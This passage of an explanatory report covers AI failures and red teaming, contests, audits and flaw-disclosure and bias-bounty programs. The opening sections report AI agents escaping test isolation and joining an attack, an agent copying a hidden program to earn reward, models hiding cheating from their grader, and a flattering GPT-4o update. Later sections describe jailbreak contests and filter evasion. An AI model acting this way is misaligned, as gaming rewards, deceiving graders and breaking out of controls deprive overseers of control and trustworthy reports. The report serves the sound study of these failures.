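OpenAI concluded that the failure was one of alignment as much as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, and the technical report has a chapter of lessons on each. On security, OpenAI says companies should stop assuming that a sophisticated attack needs constant human direction, and should use several independent safeguards so that one mistake doesn't expose everything. On alignment, it blames a rare combination of tasks that couldn't be done as set, agents that kept trying for a long time, and messages from other agents that drew them off course. It also found that cheating had become more common during training. In one exercise, an agent that was supposed to recreate a program without seeing it got hold of the original and earned a reward for copying it.

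Many specialists have been less willing to share the blame between the two. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet within months. The Israeli news site ynet reported that senior cybersecurity specialists in Israel, the United States and Europe were deeply skeptical, and in some cases openly mocking. They and a former head of Britain's civilian cyber agency said the warning ignored decades of work on isolating programs, filtering traffic and responding to incidents. In their view, an agent that escapes from a test shows that somebody designed the isolation badly and gave the agent too many permissions. They want strict security audits and traditional engineering discipline, and they think handing oversight to institutes that study alignment misses the point.

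AI safety researchers see the same escapes as an early sign of something worse. Bilal Chughtai, an alignment researcher who resigned from Google DeepMind that month, warned that humanity was running out of time to prevent a catastrophe. OpenAI and Anthropic have brought in groups such as METR to study how their models behave. By October TIME had published Booth's *AI Safety and Cybersecurity Should Be Allies. Instead, They're at Odds* (2026), which presents the quarrel partly as a fight over "who gets to decide whether it's safe".

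The security specialists have a strong case about July, because OpenAI had let many separate tests share one password, its staff had dismissed an alert, and it had resumed testing a day after finishing repairs. Any competent auditor would have objected to at least some of that. But OpenAI did have isolation and network controls of the kind the specialists recommend, and the agents got past them partly by finding weaknesses nobody knew about. The specialists could answer that good design accounts for unknown weaknesses, and OpenAI concluded the same.

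Their explanation covers less of what happened in training. Some of the models tried to hide their cheating from the program that graded them. Better isolation wouldn't remove that habit, and companies are giving agents access to real email and servers, where isolation has to be looser. OpenAI replies that its products have extra protections and that, by its own measurement, the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT could reduce the agents' tendency to attack its systems during the test more than a hundredfold. A hundredfold drop would still have left about seven of the 700 agents that joined the attack, and seven might have been enough because the agents shared passwords and tools.

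The break-in needed both failures. If the isolation had held, the agents would have cheated on a test without hurting anyone outside OpenAI, and if the agents had done the exercise as intended, the weak isolation might have gone unnoticed for years. Asking which one was the real cause therefore won't settle anything. The practical disagreement is over who should supervise the companies, and each side's preferred supervisor would miss something. A security auditor can insist on separate passwords but has no reason to look at what training rewards, while an alignment researcher may find the cheating but have no say over the network.

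The other two cases, Impact Pro and the flattering version of GPT-4o, count against relying on security audits alone, because both systems could have passed a very strict one.

### What the three cases can't prove

The alert of 27 June shows that security tools can detect trouble even when no person is behind it, and the GPT-4o update shows that a large developer's release tests can miss a serious change in behavior. These cases can't show how common such failures are. We know about them because somebody investigated and published the results. A hospital that never compares its patients by race will never discover a case like Impact Pro, and people rarely write reports about updates that a worried tester managed to stop.

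The evidence is also uneven. Independent researchers measured the health algorithm and the manufacturer confirmed their result, but most of what outsiders know about the GPT-4o release and the warnings before the break-in comes from OpenAI. The company had reasons to be frank, and its accounts are unflattering in places, but it chose what to include.

Hindsight makes the warnings look clearer than they were. Suppose OpenAI's testers had called 30 of its last 100 updates slightly off, and only one of those had turned out badly. A company that always listened to them would have held back 29 good updates to stop one bad one. If they had objected only to the bad update, ignoring them would be much harder to defend. OpenAI didn't publish how often its testers had raised such doubts before, or how many alerts like the one on 27 June were harmless. Without those figures, we can say who could have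 stopped each failure, but it is much harder to say how careless they were.

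## What red teaming finds when there is no adversary

The OpenAI staff who thought the new GPT-4o felt slightly off had been trying it by hand. Many AI companies test their models more systematically before release and call this red teaming, a term from exercises in which somebody plays the enemy. The testers now also look for failures that need no enemy, such as an image generator that draws every boss as a man. Red teaming is therefore a good test of whether security people can widen their methods to cover such failures.

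### From war games to chatbots

The term "red team" goes back to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussia and red ones for its enemy. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) recount in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that during the Cold War the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which a red team played the Soviet Union. In the 1980s the National Security Agency began using red teams to look for weaknesses in classified systems. A modern security red team may send employees fake emails, try to get into the building, and see whether the security staff notice.

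AI red teaming usually means typing prompts into a chatbot until it does something it shouldn't. The developer often helps to set up the test, and there may be no defenders to fool. Khlaaf argues that much of this is really stress testing. Engineers stress test a part by loading it until it bends or breaks, and they know how much load it has to bear. A buyer who hears that a company has "red teamed" its chatbot doesn't learn how hard anyone pushed it or what counted as passing. NIST also uses the language of stress testing in its *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024), where the purpose of red teaming is to "stress test applications".

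Majumdar and colleagues instead criticize AI companies for narrowing red teaming. Military red teams also questioned their own side's plans. After the Yom Kippur War of 1973, for example, Israeli intelligence set up a unit to challenge prevailing assumptions. By this standard, red teaming includes asking whether a company should use software to rank applicants at all. Sending a chatbot thousands of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around its rules) is closer to routine testing, and Majumdar and colleagues think computers could do much of it.

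The two traditions would treat the hiring example differently. Someone imitating an enemy would find the contractor who can edit the training data, while someone paid to question assumptions might ask whose past decisions the model learned from, which would lead them to the ordinary records that favored men.

### Microsoft's red team and the user who means no harm

Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018, at first mainly to find conventional security weaknesses. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that by October 2024 the team had carried out more than 80 operations on more than 100 products. For each operation, the team records the system, the techniques, the weakness, the effect and the person it is imitating, who may be a scammer or an ordinary user who means no harm. Bullwinkel and colleagues think a harmful answer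 is probably worse when an ordinary user gets it by accident than when somebody works to extract it. They also advise starting from the harm and working backward to its causes, much as Khlaaf does with hazards.

In one case, the testers held long conversations with a chatbot while pretending to be people in distress, including one who had lost a loved one and another who talked about self-harm. The team is working with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines for telling acceptable replies from risky ones. It classified the role-playing under "defense evasion", a heading from MITRE's catalogs of attacks. The test was useful, but the team recorded it in an attacker's vocabulary even though it had no attacker and a grieving person isn't evading anyone's defenses.

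In another case, the team asked an image generator for scenes with a secretary and a boss, without mentioning anyone's sex. They sent each prompt 50 times and labeled the people in the pictures by hand. The published account includes four of the pictures but not the counts. Fifty pictures are enough to detect a strong stereotype. If 45 of the 50 secretaries were women, for example, the generator would very probably draw women more than three-quarters of the time in the long run.

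Bullwinkel and colleagues call harms like these "pervasive but difficult to measure", and give three reasons for the difficulty. A single bad answer doesn't show how likely the same prompt is to produce another. Testers seldom know why a prompt worked, so they can't predict which others will. People disagree about what is harmful. With a conventional security hole, by contrast, a tester can usually repeat the attack, explain it and judge how serious it is. "Pervasive" is therefore the judgment of experienced testers, and the review gives no rate to support it.

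Microsoft's red team looks for these failures, but the product teams are responsible for fixing them. Repairs therefore depend on a product team acting on the red team's findings.

### Two thousand testers at DEF CON

In August 2023, a contest at DEF CON 31, a hacker convention in Las Vegas, let the public try to break eight large language models. Mislove's White House account, *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (2023), describes it as the first public event of its kind. Over two and a half days, 2,244 people took part, including 220 community college students. Business Wire's *More Than 2200 Participants Exchange More Than 165000 Messages* reports 164,208 messages in 17,469 conversations, or about eight conversations per person and nine messages per conversation.

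According to *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*, contestants had 50 minutes for 21 tasks, less than two and a half minutes each if they tried them all. KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, reported that a contestant earned 20 points for getting a model to make a false claim about a historical political figure and 50 points for getting it to show bias against a group. The organizers clearly took bias seriously, but they rewarded single biased answers. A model might recommend men for promotion slightly more often than equally good women, and no contestant would earn a point for it because each answer would look reasonable by itself.

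Although the contest was meant to imitate attackers, it did produce an important finding about ordinary users. According to the organizers' summary, reproduced in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), the most successful tactics were hard to distinguish from normal use, such as asking the model to write a story or speaking with authority about a subject. People volunteer their opinions when they chat with language models, so an innocent user may steer a model into saying what he wants to hear. The organizers published this in 2024, the year before OpenAI had to withdraw its flattering update.

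They also reported that the models didn't push users toward more extreme views. In most cases the answer was about as harmful as the question, which can still reinforce what a user believes. In a few cases the model calmed things down.

These results are less reliable for comparing models. Some companies supplied research models with little safety training, while others supplied finished products with extra filters, and the data don't show which company's model gave each answer. The 17,469 conversations average only about 104 per combination of model and task. A company could use the results to decide what to investigate, but not to estimate how often its customers would see a biased answer.

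### Public exercises in the United States and Singapore

*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) proposes that governments run exercises like this regularly. It describes a "responsibility gap" in which people tend to assume that AI laboratories alone are responsible for safety, while the companies that build products on the laboratories' models trust that the models are safe enough. Most people who can run a large red-teaming exercise work for the laboratories, and in-house teams may lack diversity and rely on the developer's own list of harms. Kennedy and colleagues want public bodies to recruit testers from the whole population, which would also help small companies that can't afford a red team.

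They base the proposal on three exercises in 2024, each organized with the nonprofit Humane Intelligence. The first, a NIST pilot in September and October, was open to any adult living in the United States. The 457 people who enrolled online tried to make three language models break their rules. The organizers then invited the 30 highest scorers to a cybersecurity conference called CAMLIS, where they tested office software from four companies against six categories of risk. The testers also assessed whether NIST's published list of generative AI risks was a useful guide. Choosing the highest scorers makes sense for finding failures, but it makes the testers less like the people who will use the software.

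The third exercise was the most ambitious search for cultural blind spots. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, brought together testers from nine countries, online and in person, to look for bias across the languages and cultures of Asia and the Pacific. Kennedy and colleagues report that it produced a method other countries can reuse and data for new tests, which Singapore is now developing. Their paper summarizes a conference presentation and covers the design of the exercises more fully than the results, so it gives little evidence of how many failures the testers found or whether any company fixed them.

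Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who create or reuse datasets for red teaming, some of whom described problems a monolingual tester would miss. One had asked a model in two languages whether using a phone for a long time would harm his eyesight. The English answer harshly told him he would inevitably ruin his vision, while the Chinese answer dismissed the worry and told him to keep using his phone. Another pointed out that a chatbot can safely call something a good question in English, but that this sounds strange in Korean.

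Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft found that a model whose safety training was only in English also refused harmful requests surprisingly well in Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. They say that languages with less training text need further study. They also point out that what counts as harm can vary between cultures, which translating the prompts doesn't address.

### NIST's comparison of three kinds of test

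The NIST pilot was part of Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), a program that compares red teaming with other ways of testing the same applications. Five organizations submitted seven applications, according to the pilot report by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues. In model testing, an application answers a fixed list of prompts. In red teaming, people try to make it break its rules. In field testing, people use it more or less as they would at home.

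NIST chose harmless tasks to stand in for dangerous ones. A television guide had to avoid revealing plot twists, which represented private or dangerous information. A travel planner had to avoid inventing facts. A meal planner had to respect people's diets and preferences, which represented avoiding harmful bias and other risks of personalization.

Red teamers were told to "break" these rules, for example by getting the travel planner to give directions for driving from San Diego to Honolulu. Field testers were asked only to plan a trip they might like. Afterward, the red teamers reported how many attacks they had tried and how many had worked, and the field testers said how likely they were to take the trip or cook the meal. Only the field testers' answers give any indication of what a mistake might lead to.

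NIST (2025) published example scores from 0 to 10, with higher scores meaning more risk.

| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

Red teaming produced the highest risk score for only one of the three applications. The television guide scored worst with ordinary users. The meal planner scored worst on eight scripted requests for hamburgers and hot dogs, including some for a vegetarian, a person with celiac disease and a person with a nut allergy. A company that relied on red teaming alone would have underestimated the risk of the television guide and the meal planner.

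These examples come from a pilot, and each kind of test combines different questions, so the exact differences mean little. NIST also warns against comparing one application with another. But the results do show that people trying hard to break a system won't necessarily find its worst problem.

Even with tasks this simple, judges often couldn't tell whether an application had failed. In one set of 741 judgments about whether an application had broken its rules, the annotators said yes 185 times, said no 445 times, and couldn't decide 111 times (15%). It would presumably be harder to agree on whether a chatbot had been condescending to an older user.

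Testing the meal planner is also a weak substitute for testing for bias. One conversation can show that the planner ignored what a user told it about her nut allergy, but the hiring gap appears only in a comparison of women with men. NIST could make that comparison in a field test with enough people, and it says field testing can help to show "whether, how often, and for whom" an interaction does harm.

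NIST is still developing the method and published a manual for planning such evaluations in September 2026. According to GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, ARIA is not a certification program, so a poor score doesn't keep a product off the market.

### How many applicants it takes to see the gap

The difference between finding a failure and measuring it is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether the hiring model really treats men and women differently. She accepts a 5% risk of announcing a gap when there is none, and wants an 80% chance (statisticians call this 80% power) of detecting the true gap between 50% and 45%. The number of qualified applicants she needs in each group is roughly:

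n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.45 × 0.55) ÷ (0.50 − 0.45)² ≈ 1,560

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. The middle part measures how much selection rates vary by luck, and the last part is the square of the gap. Halving the gap therefore roughly quadruples the number of applicants needed.

| Selection rates | Ratio | Applicants needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
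| 50% and 25% | 0.50 | about 55 |
| 50% and 40% | 0.80 | about 385 |
| 50% and 45% | 0.90 | about 1,560 |
| 50% and 48% | 0.96 | about 9,800 |

With 800 applicants in each group, a five-point gap is just twice its standard error. The auditor then has only about an even chance of detecting it, because luck will make the observed gap smaller than five points about half the time. With 50 in each group, the number of pictures Microsoft's team requested for each prompt, her chance would be about 8%.

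A red team could try to solve this by testing more people, but it would also have to change how it chooses them. In the auditor's sample of 1,560 men and 1,560 women, the model rejects about 858 qualified women. A red team could fill a report with the most shocking of these cases, such as a prize-winning engineer rejected in favor of a beginner. A fair model that selected 47.5% of each group would still reject about 819 of the women, enough for an equally shocking report. It would also reject about 819 men, but nobody looking for bias against women would collect those cases. The examples are real, but they are evidence of unequal treatment only if somebody also counts the rejected men.

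Overall failure rates have the same problem. Red teamers often report an attack success rate, the share of their attempts that worked. If 100 of 2,000 carefully chosen prompts succeed, the rate is 5%, but ordinary users don't send such prompts. Ordinary prompts give a fairer estimate but seldom turn up rare faults. A fault that occurs once in a million prompts has only a 0.2% chance of appearing in a sample of 2,000, even if it affects 50 customers a day. The strongest argument for red teaming is that a skilled tester may guess where such a fault is likely to be.

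### Proposals to widen the practice

Interviews by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues help explain why red teamers miss harms that depend on the person or develop slowly. Twenty of the 22 interviewees treated red teaming as a search for prompts that work. Nineteen studied single prompts, and only three studied longer conversations. None had worked on red teaming with experts from outside computer science. Some had reused well-known datasets and so relied on other people's definitions of harm.

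Most of them also assessed risk for a general user, without considering who would suffer from a bad answer, such as a teenager or an old man living alone. A tester who never chooses a group to protect can't compare one group with the rest. Testing single prompts also misses flattery that does its damage over months. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues cite another study in which some models were 71% more vulnerable after five turns of conversation in English. That study concerned people trying to defeat the safeguards, but it shows how much a one-prompt test can miss.

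They recommend judging whole conversations, defining harms with experts in the relevant field, and designing tests around particular communities, such as teenagers who use chatbots as companions. These proposals are sensible, but the interviews are weak evidence about the companies that build the largest models. The researchers found participants through public datasets, and fifteen were doctoral students while only three worked in industry. Microsoft's team already tests long conversations and consults psychologists.

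Majumdar and colleagues would go further and red team every stage of a system's life, from first proposal to retirement. They call this macro-level red teaming, as opposed to micro-level testing of the model, and add a "meta-level" for problems that arise when models, people and organizations interact. At the hiring company, a team of engineers, lawyers and personnel staff would first ask whether AI was necessary and what the software must never do. When the data arrived, the team would look for past discrimination in them. Once the software was running, the team would keep checking for "bias drift", a gradual change in how the system treats different groups.

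Any of these steps might have led the company to compare selection rates. But they overlap so much with ordinary risk management that a company could do the same work with Khlaaf's hazard table without calling it red teaming. As the practice widens, its name becomes a less useful description of what the team did. Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge that coordinating these steps would be difficult and that methods from cybersecurity may not transfer well to AI. They also say that a company must track, prioritize and fix what the team finds, because otherwise the exercise is only a performance. That requirement matters more for ownership than the number of stages.

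Humane Intelligence and its partners have also experimented with the format. According to CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, the AI Village asked contestants at DEF CON 32 in 2024 to find flaws that a model's published description did not mention. A successful entry therefore had to reveal more about the model than a one-off trick would.

### When to use an audit or a field study

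*Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) sensibly divides the work between red teamers, who identify failures, and field testers, who find out how often those failures occur in regular use. A red team is the better choice before a product has any users, or when one failure would be serious enough to stop a release. If a chatbot encourages suicide even once in testing, the developer has a reason to act without knowing the rate.

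An audit is better than red teaming when the question is whether a system treats groups differently and records of its decisions already exist. The hiring company has those records. If it had 1,560 qualified applicants of each sex, an auditor could compare selection rates without prompting the model. The hard part would be deciding who was equally qualified. A smaller employer might never reach 1,560, but the vendor could combine results from many customers if it also checked each job separately, so that gaps in opposite directions didn't cancel out.

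An auditor who can run the model needs far fewer cases because she can submit each résumé twice, once with a man's name and once with a woman's, and compare the results, as Coefficient Systems did in the Fairness Innovation Challenge. If the model selected 5% of candidates only under a man's name and none only under a woman's, about 160 résumés would give her an 80% chance of detecting the difference. But this test would miss a penalty for gaps in employment, because changing the name doesn't remove the gap. If more women than men have such gaps, only the records of real applicants would show the effect.

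Field studies are better than red teaming at finding harms that develop through use. Schwartz and colleagues recommend randomly assigning people to different conditions and observing them in several sessions over days or weeks. Researchers could give half the volunteers a flattering chatbot and half a more candid one, then compare their decisions a month later. This would cost much more than a contest at a convention, and the volunteers would need safeguards. Even a study with several thousand people would probably miss a fault that occurs once in a million conversations, so field studies can't replace red teaming.

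## Reporting channels and bounties for bias and other non-security flaws

A fault that occurs once in a million conversations usually turns up after a product goes on sale, when a user runs into it and needs somewhere to report it. For about 30 years, software companies have had a routine for handling reports of security holes, and many pay outsiders who find them. Several groups have tried to extend both practices to bias and other flaws that involve no attacker.

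### How outsiders report a security hole

Security specialists call the routine coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) describe it in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*. Suppose a researcher discovers that strangers can download applicants' files from the hiring company's website. The routine has six parts:

1. Report. She tells the company privately and explains how to reproduce the problem.
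2. Triage. The company's staff confirm that the hole is real and decide how urgent it is.
3. Fix. Engineers repair the hole while she keeps quiet about it.
4. Publication. She publishes her findings after a set period, typically 90 days.
5. Identifier. If other organizations use the same software, the CVE program can give the hole a number, so that they can check whether they have it too.
6. Legal protection. Her private report is evidence that she acted in good faith, which helps her if the company considers suing.

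Google researchers followed this routine in 2023, after they got ChatGPT to repeat parts of its training data. They told OpenAI privately and waited 90 days before publishing.

The FDA requires medical device makers to run disclosure programs, and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires the same of software manufacturers. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu et al., 2026) cites research finding that disclosure by outsiders led companies to release patches much sooner.

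### What breaks when the flaw is bias

Suppose the same researcher finds the hiring model's five-point gap between men and women. The CVE program wouldn't assign the gap a number, because it covers only weaknesses that someone can exploit to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability. Even attacks on machine learning have been hard to fit into the program. When Cattell and colleagues wrote, it had recognized two vulnerabilities in machine learning systems. A method of getting malicious files past the antivirus software Cylance had received an official warning but no CVE number.

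The vendor may have to retrain the model, change its design or stop selling it for that purpose, because the gap can't be patched like a hole in a website. Customers usually can't see which version of an online model they are using, and an outsider can't reproduce the original problem after an update, so she may never know whether the vendor fixed the gap or changed something else.

There is also no agreed way to grade the severity of these flaws. People expect machine learning systems to make mistakes, so a spam filter's maker learns little from one misfiled email, and even thousands may only be useful as examples for the next round of training. Cattell and colleagues point out that developers won't accept some other mistakes even once. Most reports of bias fall between these extremes, and somebody has to judge each one.

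The vendor can also dispute that the gap is a flaw. It may say that the model is meant to predict whom its customers would hire, and does so well. It may reject the researcher's figures on statistical grounds that only it can check, because it holds the data. The researcher may also be wrong, if her sample is skewed. Cattell and colleagues worry about both mistakes, since the public loses out when a company ignores a real bias and also when people lose trust in a system that works.

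Finally, one flaw can affect many developers' models. Longpre and colleagues describe researchers who found flaws in several developers' models and asked where to report them. They usually had to fill in a different form for each developer. There is little evidence that developers pass such reports on to competitors, even when the competitors' models may have the same flaw.

The usual 90 days of secrecy are also harder to justify for the hiring gap, because publishing it gives hardly anyone a new way to do harm, whereas publishing an unfixed security hole helps thieves. If 100,000 qualified women apply in a year and 5,000 of them miss out on a place because of the gap, about 1,200 would miss out during a 90-day wait. The vendor still needs time to check the figures, but a few weeks might be enough.

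### Judging a model by its own documentation

Cattell and colleagues propose a similar routine for AI, called coordinated flaw disclosure. They define a flaw as any unexpected behavior outside the model's stated intent and scope. The vendor states both in an extended model card, a public document that also describes how well the model should perform and which problems the vendor doesn't plan to fix. In one of their examples, the vendor of an image generator promises in the card that the model will show people in each profession at the rates found in the US population. An outsider could hold the vendor to that promise without proving that anyone can exploit the flaw.

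The reporter submits inputs, the model's outputs and an argument that they contradict the model card. The vendor first checks whether the data support the argument, then whether the card rules out the behavior. If the vendor rejects the report, the reporter can appeal to an independent panel. The panel can see the vendor's confidential data, so a company can't win a statistical dispute by keeping its figures secret. Software then reruns the reported examples on later versions of the model, because an update may bring back a fault that an earlier one removed.

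Suppose the hiring vendor's card says that selection rates for equally qualified men and women will differ by no more than two points. The five-point gap is then a flaw, and the researcher needs only enough data to show that it isn't due to chance. If the card says instead that the model ranks applicants as the customer's recruiters would, she can't report the gap as a flaw. The vendor writes the card, so the proposal rewards vendors who promise little. Cattell and colleagues contrast Meta's Llama 2, which had an extensive card, with a Mistral model that had a sparse one because the company meant others to build on the model.

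Their answer is a "common use" clause. Once enough people use a model for some purpose, reports can cover that purpose, whether or not the vendor planned for it. They leave open how many people are enough. They also expect the panel to tolerate small deviations from a promise of no bias if the deviations are within industry standards. A hiring vendor could point out that its ratio of 0.90 is above the American rule of thumb of 0.8, and the panel might well agree.

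### One report for many recipients

In 2025 Longpre and others argued for disclosure by outsiders in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. In 2026 many of the same people presented FLARE-AI, a working tool for such disclosure. They began by comparing 12 existing channels run by AI developers, security agencies and incident databases. Only three accepted anonymous reports, which could matter to an applicant who still hopes to work for the company. The forms ranged from seven to 53 fields. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels.

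FLARE-AI is a single online form that accepts any kind of flaw. It starts with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Possessing such material can be a crime even for someone reporting it, so people who answer yes to the last question get directions to the right authorities. Further questions about attackers appear only when misuse is plausible. Someone reporting the hiring gap could answer yes, no and no, and would not have to describe an attacker.

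The form requires only six answers but accepts up to 30. It turns the answers into a file that other organizations' software can read, and the reporter chooses who receives it from a list of developers, security agencies, databases and coordinators. This handles the problem of many vendors better than the earlier proposal because one report can reach several vendors at once.

The tool does less for the hiring gap. A small hiring vendor may not be on the list, and it doesn't prepare reports for regulators. Its flaw categories draw on OWASP's lists, which have no entry for unequal treatment, so someone reporting bias may have to describe it mainly through the form's separate list of harms.

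The evidence so far concerns the form's design. Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations between June and August 2025. The list includes developers, security agencies and academics but no equality regulator. Security researchers tried early versions by reporting real flaws they had already found, and their complaints about confusing terms and missing "unknown" options led to changes. Nobody has yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs, and Longpre and colleagues leave both questions for future research.

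### What large AI companies pay for

A reporting channel is more attractive if it pays. The table below covers four companies that run or have run bounties for AI products, combining descriptions by Cattell and colleagues and by Longpre and colleagues. Some of the descriptions date from 2023 and 2024, and the companies may have changed their rules since.

| Company | Covered | Not covered, or handled elsewhere |
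|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security flaws in ChatGPT and in its interface for programmers | Harmful content, which people report on a separate form |
| Anthropic | Security vulnerabilities, and model safety problems in a separate bounty | Model safety reports from people it has not invited |
| Google | Privacy and security attacks, theft of a model's weights, three of four kinds of prompt attack | The fourth kind of prompt attack, and content that breaks its rules |
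| Microsoft | Prompt injections that expose another user's privileged information | Other prompt injections |

None of these descriptions lists unequal treatment as something a company pays for. Longpre and colleagues say that many AI bounties exclude bias, unfairness and misinformation. This is good evidence for critics of attacker-centered thinking, because companies have adopted a security practice along with its idea of what counts as a problem. But Microsoft's rule also excludes many attacks, so part of the explanation may be that companies pay for findings they can verify and fix.

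### Bias bounties from Twitter to the Pentagon

A few organizations have paid specifically for reports of bias. Kucenko, Dennler and He (2025), in *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties*, found five bias bounty programs, of which four were public and one was a private service that the security platform Bugcrowd sells to its customers.

| Organizer | Year | What people examined | Time allowed | Prize money |
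|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 2021 | A model that cropped pictures | 1 week | $7,000 |
| Bias Buccaneers, a nonprofit | 2022 | A dataset made for the contest | 6 weeks | $16,000 |
| US Department of Defense | 2024 | An open-source language model | 6 weeks | $24,000 |
| Humane Intelligence | 2024 | Datasets, in three contests | 6 weeks to 2 months each | About $10,000 each |

All five organizers were American. The programs were all contests with deadlines, so someone who noticed a bias a month after a contest closed had nowhere to claim a reward. Kucenko and colleagues searched only for English-language material up to November 2024, so they may have missed other programs.

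Twitter held its contest after users complained in 2020 that its picture-cropping tool showed racial bias. The company analyzed the tool, published its findings and withdrew part of it. In 2021 it gave the model and code to anyone with an account on the security platform HackerOne and asked them to find harms that its own analysis had missed. Four judges scored the entries, using criteria adapted from security. They considered how easily an attacker could cause the harm if an entry used doctored pictures, and how likely the harm was if it used ordinary ones. Unintentional harms earned more points than intentional ones. Five winners shared the prize money, with $3,500 for first place. Twitter's organizers reported that entries covered kinds of bias beyond race and gender.

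According to Kucenko and colleagues, the Algorithmic Justice League, which studies harms from AI, saw value in the contest but also several faults. The users who had first complained got nothing. Twitter didn't publish the winners' scores, so other organizers couldn't learn how the scoring system worked in practice. Entries scored higher if a harm affected more people, which discouraged people from looking for harm to small groups such as trans people. The contest was also a low-risk test for Twitter, because the tool's faults were already public. Twitter hasn't held another contest like it.

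The Defense Department offered the most money, with prizes for three winners and for others who passed a qualifying stage. Its contest was open only to people in the United States and gave them no special access to the model's workings. Kucenko and colleagues couldn't tell from public information whether participants were free to publish their findings. If they weren't, the department could learn about a bias without the public finding out.

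### Two days of flaw reports at DEF CON 32

*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of a trial. In August 2024 the AI Village, a group that runs events at DEF CON, used its second public red-teaming contest to try out coordinated flaw disclosure. Participants tested OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, together with WildGuard, a filter for harmful requests and answers. The organizers wrote a model card that deliberately claimed too much and challenged people to prove it wrong. Over two days, 495 people submitted 200 reports and earned $7,400 of the $10,000 available.

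The judges asked whether each report was important, whether the evidence supported it and whether the behavior contradicted the card. Most participants tried to get past the filter, and many submitted a single prompt that had worked. The judges returned most of these, because one failure is weak evidence of a flaw in a system that everyone expects to fail sometimes. If a card lists a 2% miss rate for harmful requests, a fair sample of 200 such requests should contain about four misses, so 20 misses would be strong evidence of a flaw.

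The judges changed the rules during the first day and began paying $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for evidence of a systematic failure. Participants could then mass-produce jailbreaks and earn $50 for each, so by the end of the day the judges had stopped paying for individual jailbreaks. One security engineer found the judges' demands frustrating but learned to write systematic reports. He earned $2,350, nearly a third of all the money, including $1,000 for the best body of work. Given the total paid, the judges can't have made more than twelve $500 awards for 200 reports.

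OLMo's model card could be read as offering legal advice, so a policy researcher asked the model for some instead of looking for a way around its filter. OLMo readily gave it, and some of it was wrong or invented. This was a serious flaw even without an attacker, because lawyers had already harmed their clients by filing court papers that cited cases chatbots had made up. The judges responded by changing the card to rule out legal advice.

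McGregor and colleagues say that this substantially reduces the chance of similar harm among responsible users. They didn't measure the effect, and it would depend on how many users read the card. A hiring vendor could respond to the researcher's report in the same way, by stating on the card that it hasn't tested the model for equal treatment. The gap would no longer contradict the card, but the model would select as few women as before. McGregor and colleagues also discuss a stricter card that lists the permitted uses and excludes everything else. That would at least make the vendor say whether it supports using the model for hiring.

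The exercise's software recorded every prompt and answer, so participants couldn't mislead the judges by showing only the failures. While checking the reports, the organizers found a mistake in their own setup. When WildGuard detected a harmful request, the system instructed OLMo to refuse but did not block the answer. The judges needed legal experts for some reports. McGregor and colleagues advise companies that can't assess reports about a particular use to consider prohibiting that use.

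The trial was a weaker test of independent judgment because the judges came from the Allen Institute and its safety partner, UL Research Institutes. Volunteers were there to help participants make their case. The Allen Institute had also invited hackers to find flaws in its model, so it was likely to be more cooperative than a vendor facing a lawsuit.

### A bounty that software can judge

Judging reports by hand is slow. *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties* (Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth, 2022) introduces a bounty in which a program judges them. It works for models whose predictions are right or wrong, such as one that predicts whether a person has a job. A participant submits a rule that picks out a group of people and a new model that makes fewer mistakes on that group. Requiring a better model prevents complaints about cases that no model could get right, such as photographs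 of covered faces.

The program tests the submission on data set aside for the purpose. If μ is the group's share of all the people, and Δ is the amount by which the new model lowers the group's error rate, the program accepts the submission when

μ × Δ ≥ ε

where ε is a threshold that the organizer chooses. The program then uses the new model for everyone in the group and the old one for everyone else, so the overall error falls by μ × Δ.

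Suppose a model is wrong about 10% of people overall, and about 25% of people in a group that makes up 20% of the population. A participant submits a model that is wrong about only 15% of the group. The improvement is 0.20 × (0.25 − 0.15) = 0.02, so the overall error falls from 10% to 8%. The error rate for people outside the group stays at 6.25%.

If the threshold is one percentage point, the program accepts this submission. Each accepted submission lowers the overall error by at least a point, and the error can't fall below zero, so the program can accept at most ten submissions for a model that starts at 10%. The organizer can also set a budget in advance. At $1,000 per point of improvement, this participant would earn $2,000, and the whole bounty would cost at most $10,000.

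Groups can overlap, so a later submission for people over 50 might undo an earlier improvement for women. Globus-Harris and colleagues add a step that prevents this, apart from small statistical errors. They contrast their method with the usual approach to fairness, in which developers choose the groups in advance and often accept lower overall accuracy to get more equal results.

These guarantees are weaker when the program has only a sample of people to test on. It then promises only that each accepted improvement is at least half the threshold, so the example could involve up to 20 acceptances. The proof also requires a sample of at least

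n = 65 × ln(2U/δ) ÷ ε³

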